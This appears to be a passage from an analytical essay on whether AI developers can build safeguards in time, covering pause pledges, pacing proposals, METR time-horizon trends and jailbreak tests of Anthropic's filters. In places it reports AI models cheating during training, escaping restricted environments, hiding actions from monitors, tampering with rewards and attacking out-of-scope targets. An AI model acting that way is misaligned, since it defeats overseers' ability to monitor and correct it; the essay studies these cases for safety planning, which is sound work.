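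They make an exception for measures that also soften the fall, such as handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but also give her something to grab. This distinction is useful for sorting safety processes. A filter that lets a company release a model it would otherwise hold back is like chalk, while a rehearsed procedure for shutting a model down is closer to a handle. Most developers build both, and a company that earns customers' trust through safety can spend the revenue on larger models. That makes the third premise fairly plausible for AI, but the conclusion doesn't follow if growth is limited or the safeguards are good enough.

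### The argument for staying in front

Developers also use the growth forecast to explain why they build powerful AI. They reason that if it is coming soon no matter who builds it, careful companies should be among the leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how a leading company is meant to influence the others. Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few people have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

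Amodei admits there is "a real tension here". A leading company has more influence over its competitors, but it also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. It is hard to check whether the record supports the strategy, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

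Exponential growth itself makes the strategy harder. If the leader's best model is c times as capable as its closest rival's, the lead in time is

d × log₂(c)

A model twice as capable as the competition is 12 months ahead if capabilities double every year, but only four months ahead if they double every four months. The leader can't pause development for longer than that without being overtaken, unless the others pause too. Faster growth therefore leaves the leader less time for safety work, while also creating more of it.

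The two uses of the forecast are consistent if the leader is willing to spend its lead on safety, and if the lead and the influence it brings gain more time for safety than the company's own research takes away. A company that treats every pause as a threat to its lead fails the first condition. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the exchange is worthwhile. He thinks Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own standard of safety is still badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can influence its rivals from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for leading but not for taking part.

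### Promises that competition wore down

If a developer promises to prepare or to pause, the promise has to survive commercial pressure. Some of the best-known early promises did not.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over those four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received its promised share.

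Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the share of its computing power going to safety would have shrunk as the company grew, because the 20 per cent referred to a fixed amount. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25 per cent of the total after four years. Safety resources have to grow as fast as the company to remain a constant share of its work.

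In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This policy has some logic, because withholding dangerous help protects fewer people if anyone can get it from a rival's model. But it could also let the least careful company near the frontier lower the standard for everyone, since each developer could cite another's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

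In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which had applied regardless of what its competitors did. It replaced the pledge with a narrower commitment to delay development if it had a significant lead and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. When several companies are close together, none of them has a significant lead, so such a commitment would not require any of them to stop. Racing is also most likely to make companies careless when they are close together.

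Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring its policy when it published the new version. Test results had been too ambiguous to make a strong public case that a threshold had been reached. The political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And the company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models became that dangerous. It could have kept the pause pledge by defining the next level's safeguards loosely, but thought this would go against the policy's intention.

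Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping the company's model training would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. He denied that the company had given in to commercial incentives. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told the magazine that methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

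Kaplan's reason may be sound, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. The difference was that keeping the pledge now looked likely to require a sacrifice. Superalignment should also worry advocates of early preparation, because OpenAI started early and still dissolved the team before its work was due.

### What companies stopped in 2026

Companies nevertheless paused more of their work in 2026 than one might have expected from their earlier record. In February, the month Anthropic dropped its pledge, staff noticed signs of cheating in Claude Mythos Preview and undid three days of its training. In April, besides freezing its training environments, the company paused most new features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual work. After the summer's incidents,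 Anthropic suspended external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and it stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found several ways to do so, including previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

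Both companies stopped because they had found something wrong. In November, however, Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report, quotes Amodei as saying that this was "not due to any safety or security incidents". The company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. It did all this in the month its shares began trading, when it had strong commercial reasons to hurry.

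These pauses weaken the claim that no company will slow down under competition, but they don't replace the old pledge. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The six-week delay is also short. If the resources available for training doubled every six months, they would grow by about 17 per cent in that time. The company can make up much of the delay when it resumes, unless it also postpones later models or keeps them smaller than it could make them.

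### From one company to the whole field

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which would need coordination between industry and government. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter supporting pacing across the field. The signatories said the world might need "the option to buy time", because automated AI research could improve models faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

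The letter is about making it possible to stop together. It doesn't demand an immediate pause or commit any signatory or company to slow down. Kaplan's signature is therefore consistent with what he told *TIME*, where he had rejected stopping alone.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He therefore argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. They would still train new models, but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside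 evaluators would confirm that they had.

Only one of Amodei's three steps bound Anthropic. The company promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access to its work, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Some banking supervisors work inside banks in the same way. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, which would be legally difficult without government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that all four of the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day Amodei's essay came out.

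By the start of December, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had committed to do the same. thezvi thinks neither has delivered the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. The White House had brokered a voluntary accord that advocated similar steps and set up a line with China for reporting AI incidents. There was still no binding limit on the pace of development.

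In the second essay, Amodei called for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next generation, except for safety work. The law would also let regulators block a model whose abilities had passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Anthropic adopted the waiting period voluntarily but set it at 14 days, which Amodei said the company might increase.

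Fourteen days is a small delay at present. If a new model came every six months, the delay would lengthen the cycle by at most 8 per cent, because staff could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. If AI shortened the cycle to a month, the delay could lengthen it by almost half. The wait would also limit any chain of models, each building the next, to at most about 26 generations a year. A fixed wait therefore slows growth most when growth is fastest, but 26 generations a year would still be far too many for people to check properly.

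At the end of November, OpenAI made its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The company didn't give a figure for any limit or say who should enforce it. Amodei's proposed law would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, and he didn't suggest values either. Both companies have accepted that growth should depend on safety, but they have left open where to set the limits, which is the decision that would slow them down.

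### What a pause requires

Slowing down still requires safety processes, because somebody has to know when to stop. Anthropic undid three days of training in February because its staff saw the model writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The company had not noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training. The difference was mainly better monitoring, and a promise to pause would have been useless if nobody had seen the problem.

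A pause across the industry also needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI has begun publishing its progress on this measure. Scaling laws could let a company predict when a model would reach a perplexity limit, but the limit would not show which dangerous abilities the model had gained. Companies would also need to test on the same text and make sure no model had already trained on it.

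Trust is also a problem. OpenAI says that its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether other companies follow comparable standards. Outsiders have similar trouble judging OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported in October that an earlier review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. A competitor deciding whether to join a pause would want better evidence than OpenAI's own statement.

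Finally, developers need useful work to do during the pause. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models give researchers much more to work with. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved as much. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

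His argument is persuasive about alignment research but less so about everything else. Developers could have used extra time in 2023 to secure their weights, train evaluators and work out how to verify a pause, none of which required stronger models.

MIRI's proposal would need less testing, because governments would restrict the computing power available for training without first establishing what each model could do. Inspectors would count chips and watch data centres. But governments would have to track chips across borders, agree on inspections and decide what to do about violations, all of which takes time. The employees who signed the July letter say the world doesn't yet have the tools for a deliberate slowdown. If governments don't start building those tools until a pause is urgent, AI will keep improving while they build them.

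## How much warning exponential growth leaves

If governments put off building the tools for a slowdown, or companies put off building safeguards, the time they have left depends on how far AI still is from the dangerous level and how fast it is approaching that level. Whether that is enough time depends on how long the work takes.

### When the work has to start

Let M be the level at which some measure of ability becomes dangerous, and suppose the measure doubles every T months. If a safety process takes P months to build, work must start by the time the measure reaches

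M × 2^(−P/T)

because P/T doublings then remain. The same reasoning gives the warning time. If the first recognised sign comes at a fraction s of the dangerous level, the warning time is T × log₂(1/s) months.

Anthropic took 20 months to get from its first policy to working Level 3 protections. If capabilities double every four months, they double five times in that period, so a project of that length has to start when they are at 1/32 of the dangerous level. If they double every seven months, it has to start at about 1/7. Suppose models become dangerous when they can finish tasks that take a person 32 hours. Work would have to begin when they could manage one-hour tasks if capabilities double every four months, or tasks of nearly four and a half hours if they double every seven.

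This assumes that somebody knows where the dangerous level is, and developers have had trouble recognising it even in a finished model. A tenfold error in M moves the date by log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That is 13 months if T is 4 and 23 months if T is 7, so the error matters more when growth is slower. Suppose the true level is ten times lower than a company thinks. If T is 4 and the company starts at 1/32 of the level it assumed, it has less than 7 months left instead of 20. If T is 7 and it starts at 1/7 of the assumed level, it passed the true one more than three months ago.

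Underestimating the growth rate can also leave too little time. A company that expects a doubling every seven months will start a 20-month job at 1/7 of the dangerous level. If doublings come every four months instead, it will have only 11 months to finish.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's first testing schedule. In November 2023 Amodei estimated that available computation was growing eightfold a year. At that rate, the fourfold increase between tests takes eight months and the sixfold safety buffer lasts a little over ten. If Anthropic tested only after each fourfold increase, the first warning could come as little as two months before the threshold. But Anthropic also promised to test every three months, so the warning would come at least seven months before.

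Amodei's figure was for raw computation, while the policy was based on effective compute, which also rises as training methods improve. If better methods doubled the value of each unit of computation every year, effective compute would grow 16-fold a year. The buffer would then last less than eight months, and the guaranteed warning would be less than five months.

None of these periods is close to the 20 months Level 3 took. At eightfold growth a year, covering that time would have required a 32-fold buffer. The schedule therefore depended on the company starting work on the protections long before a test triggered the need for them, which it did. It also depended on the company's promise to pause if the protections weren't ready, which the company later withdrew.

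### How fast capabilities have grown

The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page tracking the results, describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the model's chance of success as the tasks get longer, and the 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

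GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on an earlier version of the test. Among tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had varied results on the rest. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do half of everything a person does in two hours.

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time depends on where the trend line begins. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above.

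| Period | Doubling time | Where a 20-month project must start | Effect of a tenfold error in the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1/9 of the dangerous level | 21 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1/25 | 14 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1/117 | 10 months |

A company that plans for the fastest of these rates will finish two years early if growth turns out to be the slowest. If it plans for the slowest and growth turns out to be the fastest, it will finish 11 months late. Which mistake is worse depends on the losses from being early and late, as in the inequality used to justify building early.

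*METR Time Horizons*, an online post, shows how quickly such estimates diverge. It compares the original trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, with one in which it doubles about every three and a half months and a third in which fast growth slows back to the seven-month rate. Starting from a horizon of five hours, a year of growth gives 16 hours on the slow trend and 54 on the fast one.

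METR's tests could not have distinguished those outcomes, because the organisation considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task set. To find the limit of a model's ability, it needs tasks the model fails. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the set was nearly exhausted.

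Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, scored about 12 hours, twice as long as the previous leader, GPT-5.2. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or nearly 15 months if the doubling time T is 4 months. We therefore can't use a single measurement near the ceiling to predict to within a year when a danger will arrive.

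The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to about five months of growth if the doubling time, T, is 4 months. The doubling time could also change if stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, but it was impossible to test for this bias with the published data.

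METR has since added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled its November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

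### The same progress in points and in doublings

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models gain a roughly constant number of points a year, which makes a roughly straight line on a graph. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's in-house version of the index.

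The straight line and METR's exponential describe much the same progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam notes that each doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon has corresponded to about five index points. At fourteen points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023.

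Two people who describe AI progress as steady and as exponential may therefore be looking at the same models, and they should start work on the same day. A 20-month project has to begin when models are 23 points below the dangerous level on the index, or at about 1/25 of the dangerous time horizon. The choice of scale affects how urgent this feels, and the index may be easier to plan with because people have poor intuition for exponential growth.

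Neither scale measures harm. The possible damage rises steadily if each doubling of the horizon adds about the same amount, but if damage is proportional to the horizon, it doubles whenever the horizon does. METR's data can't show which is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs from one danger to another.

Equal steps on a scale may not be equally hard either. The statistician William Fithian re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the jump from 3 minutes to 30 between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's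 o1 at the end of 2024, so some of the rapid growth in that period may have come from the scale.

### Whether the trend will hold

Growth that will level off can look exponential for a long time. On the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is still 90 per cent of its starting value. METR doesn't fit such a curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data would change the estimated ceiling enormously.

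An S-curve would also help less than it might seem to. Suppose the dangerous level is half the ceiling and the early doubling time is four months. Growth from 1/32 of the dangerous level to that level would take 24 months on the S-curve and 20 months if it stayed exponential. The S-curve removes the danger only if its ceiling is below the dangerous level, and nobody has shown that for AI. Some exponential trends last a long time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, has lasted more than 50 years.

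Recent extrapolations have tended to predict dates that were too late. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts how a forecaster expected, early in 2026, that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and a month later considered this far too cautious. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a larger miss on a different measure, the time horizon of models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its researchers had expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though it came close to the limit of their test. This measure matters to staff who read models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

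These are only two forecasts, and people are more likely to write about the ones that went wrong. Still, the two forecasts show that a trend can be a poor guide even over a few months.

The growth rate may be rising. METR spent 11 weeks examining unpublished data at Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, also with great uncertainty. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors.

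If the doubling time shrinks while a project is under way, an early start gives less time than planned. A team that starts at 1/32 of the dangerous level, when the doubling time is four months, expects to have 20 months. If the doubling time falls to two months after the first eight months, the remaining three doublings take only six. The team then has 14 months instead of 20, even though it started on time under the old trend.

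There are other explanations for the speed-up. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs appear to account for a large part of it. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders are also likely to notice an acceleration late. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise steady pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) That reading no longer fit the data once METR included unreleased Anthropic models. A government or customer that estimates T from public models may therefore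 be using an outdated estimate.

### What a success on a test is worth

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, praises the care METR took over its tasks but thinks the graph rests on a flawed premise. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and to counting a model as able to do tasks it gets right only half the time. Fithian's results partly support the first objection, since human time was a poor guide to difficulty over part of the range.

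The second objection changes the numbers considerably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon is double that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the 80 per cent horizon is only slightly longer than GPT-5.2's 66 minutes.

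Toby Ord has suggested a simple model of why longer tasks are harder, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. The 80 per cent horizon should then be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about 1/70 of it. Ord's model would predict an 80 per cent horizon of nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, which was much less reliable than that.

METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so higher reliability should arrive on the same trend, only later. The gap between 70 minutes and 12 hours is about 3.4 doublings, or 13 months if T is 4 months. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

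How much reliability matters depends on the danger. An attacker trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, and can try again. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A 50 per cent horizon may therefore come too late as a warning of such attacks. Someone growing a virus can't try again as easily and may not know which step went wrong, so the higher reliability standard is probably the better guide there.

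Cost is another reason for doubt. Ord has asked whether the cost of running agents is rising exponentially along with the length of the tasks they can do. If so, part of the trend would come from developers spending more on computation. Spending is indeed going up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least 23,000 dollars' worth a day.

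High costs could give developers warning. If an ability at first costs ten times what a criminal group can pay, and the price halves every year, developers have more than three years before the group can afford it. They don't have that extra time with a government that can pay the full price from the start.

Other critics say the tests are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. METR acknowledges that a computer can score all of its original tasks, that none involves working with other agents, and that few carry a penalty for mistakes. It bases its human completion times on people new to the task, who are likely to be slower than a professional who knows the project.

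Naam compared the horizons implied by benchmark scores with records of real work inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, he estimated the real horizon at about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

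A fixed gap would not add much warning. As Naam says, even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings, which take a little over two years if T is 4 months. His second finding matters more, because if real work is on a slower trend, the warning is longer at every stage.

OpenAI's own figures partly suggest otherwise. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, which implies that their horizon at a 23 per cent success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's figures are for 80 per cent success, so both could be right. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do, and results ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring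 training runs to 25 per cent for one kind of programming.

Epoch found a similar difference between test scores and useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's operations. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### From the trend to the danger

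A measure of software skill is useful as a warning of a danger only if the two rise together. Cybersecurity fits this condition best, because some of METR's tasks test it and a computer can check the result of an attack, as it can with a programming exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks.

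The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model, without being asked, attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. The runs were all simulated, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The result depends on what the model was inclined to do as well as what it could do. A time horizon measures only ability, so even a perfect forecast of it would not have shown the need to prepare for this behaviour.

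OpenAI's decisions give a rough idea of how quickly one level of cyber danger can follow another. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. Nearly seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Critical is the top level of OpenAI's framework and roughly covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

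If horizons doubled every four months, they grew a little over threefold between the two decisions. A company that needed 20 months to build protections for Critical, and started only at the High designation, would have finished 13 months late. For 20 months' warning, the High threshold would have had to be set at a horizon 1/32 as long as the Critical one.

These are the dates of company decisions, and the abilities may have appeared at other times. The true interval was shorter than seven months if the February model was really below High, and longer if an earlier model had reached High unnoticed. This is also a single case, from the field where AI has probably been advancing fastest.

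Biological weapons risk has a much weaker link to the trend in programming tasks. Part of the work happens in a laboratory, where a model can't check the result of its advice and a beginner may lack the manual skill to follow it. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that biological risks might soon follow the cyber ones, but a developer can't predict when from a doubling time for programming tasks. That prediction needs separate evidence, which takes time to collect.

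### How long protection and evidence take

The table shows how much capabilities would grow while various pieces of work are under way.

| Work | Time | Growth if T = 4 | Growth if T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's examination of Anthropic's progress | 11 weeks | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Biology trial, from testing to publication | About 8 months | 4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| An annual report | 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
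| Anthropic's Level 3 protections | 20 months | 32-fold | 7-fold |
| An imaginary three-year security programme | 36 months | 512-fold | 35-fold |

The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, and by October its leaders had decided that one report a year was too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that the longest software tasks the best systems could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. The report's leaders began publishing shorter updates between the main reports. A change like this is often the easiest remedy, because no organisation can set T alone but it can sometimes reduce its own P.

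Security for model weights is harder to speed up. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. Anthropic cited RAND's view that nobody can yet reach SL5, so there isn't even an approximate value of P to use in the formula.

If SL5 took three years, as in the last row of the table, and T were 4, work would have to begin at 1/512 of the capability level that required it. For a danger that arrived with 32-hour tasks, work would have to start when models could do tasks of less than four minutes, roughly the horizon of GPT-4. Hardly anyone would have approved the expense on that evidence. Projects this long have to start on the basis of a forecast or come with a plan to slow AI development until they are finished.

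Evidence can also go out of date before it is published. The biology trial that Anthropic cited as an example tested models in mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then, METR's time horizon for software tasks had risen from about two hours for the best models of spring 2025 to about 12 hours. Models' biology capabilities may not have improved as fast, but a finding that the older models gave little help would have been weak reassurance about the newer ones.

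A trial's delay is a particular problem for a developer that waits for the result before building protections. If the trial takes eight months and the protections take 20, the developer needs 28 months, or seven doublings if T is 4. The trial would have to begin at 1/128 of the dangerous level, where it would almost certainly find nothing. A developer that builds the protections while the trial runs can start both at 1/32 of that level and use the result to decide whether to switch the protections on.

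## How processes built early fared when they were needed

Anthropic began working on its filters against biological weapons before it knew whether any of its models needed them. These filters have the longest public record of any safeguard that developers built early, starting four months before the company turned them on for customers in May 2025.

### Better filters, one version at a time

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early trial in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method for getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

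The team then trained a more practical version and tested it on attacks that were new to it. A model with these filters refused more than 95 per cent of the attacks, compared with 14 per cent without them. The filters needed 23.7 per cent more computation and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of users' requests. Sharma and colleagues considered this practical. But a year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the first version, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They tested three successors.

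| Version | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter for everything, better filter for what it flags | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

A serious weakness here means a method that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The first version judged questions and answers separately. Reading them together worked better but took about 50 per cent more computation, and the two-stage design then cut the computation to less than a fifth. The final version's first stage reuses calculations that Claude already makes while writing, so it can screen all traffic while adding almost no computation. Anthropic puts the total extra computation at about 1 per cent. The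 final version wrongly refuses about 500 harmless requests in a million, down from about 3,800 in the first version.

There is stronger evidence that the filters became cheaper and less intrusive than that they became harder to beat. If the final version had been as easy to beat as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thinks the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's own programmes.

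Even so, the filters are probably the best example in favor of building early. One of Anthropic's co-founders had expected a safety process to take three or four passes, and the filters took about that many. If the company had waited to start until it was sure a model was dangerous, it would have had to protect that model with an expensive first version.

A more demanding test came in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic judged able to give significant help to someone making a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released the model with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate harmless questions from dangerous ones, and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of diverted biology questions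 by about 85 per cent. The filter still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Having a working method therefore let the company release a dangerous model sooner, but people with ordinary medical questions had to use a weaker one.

### Where the filters were not running

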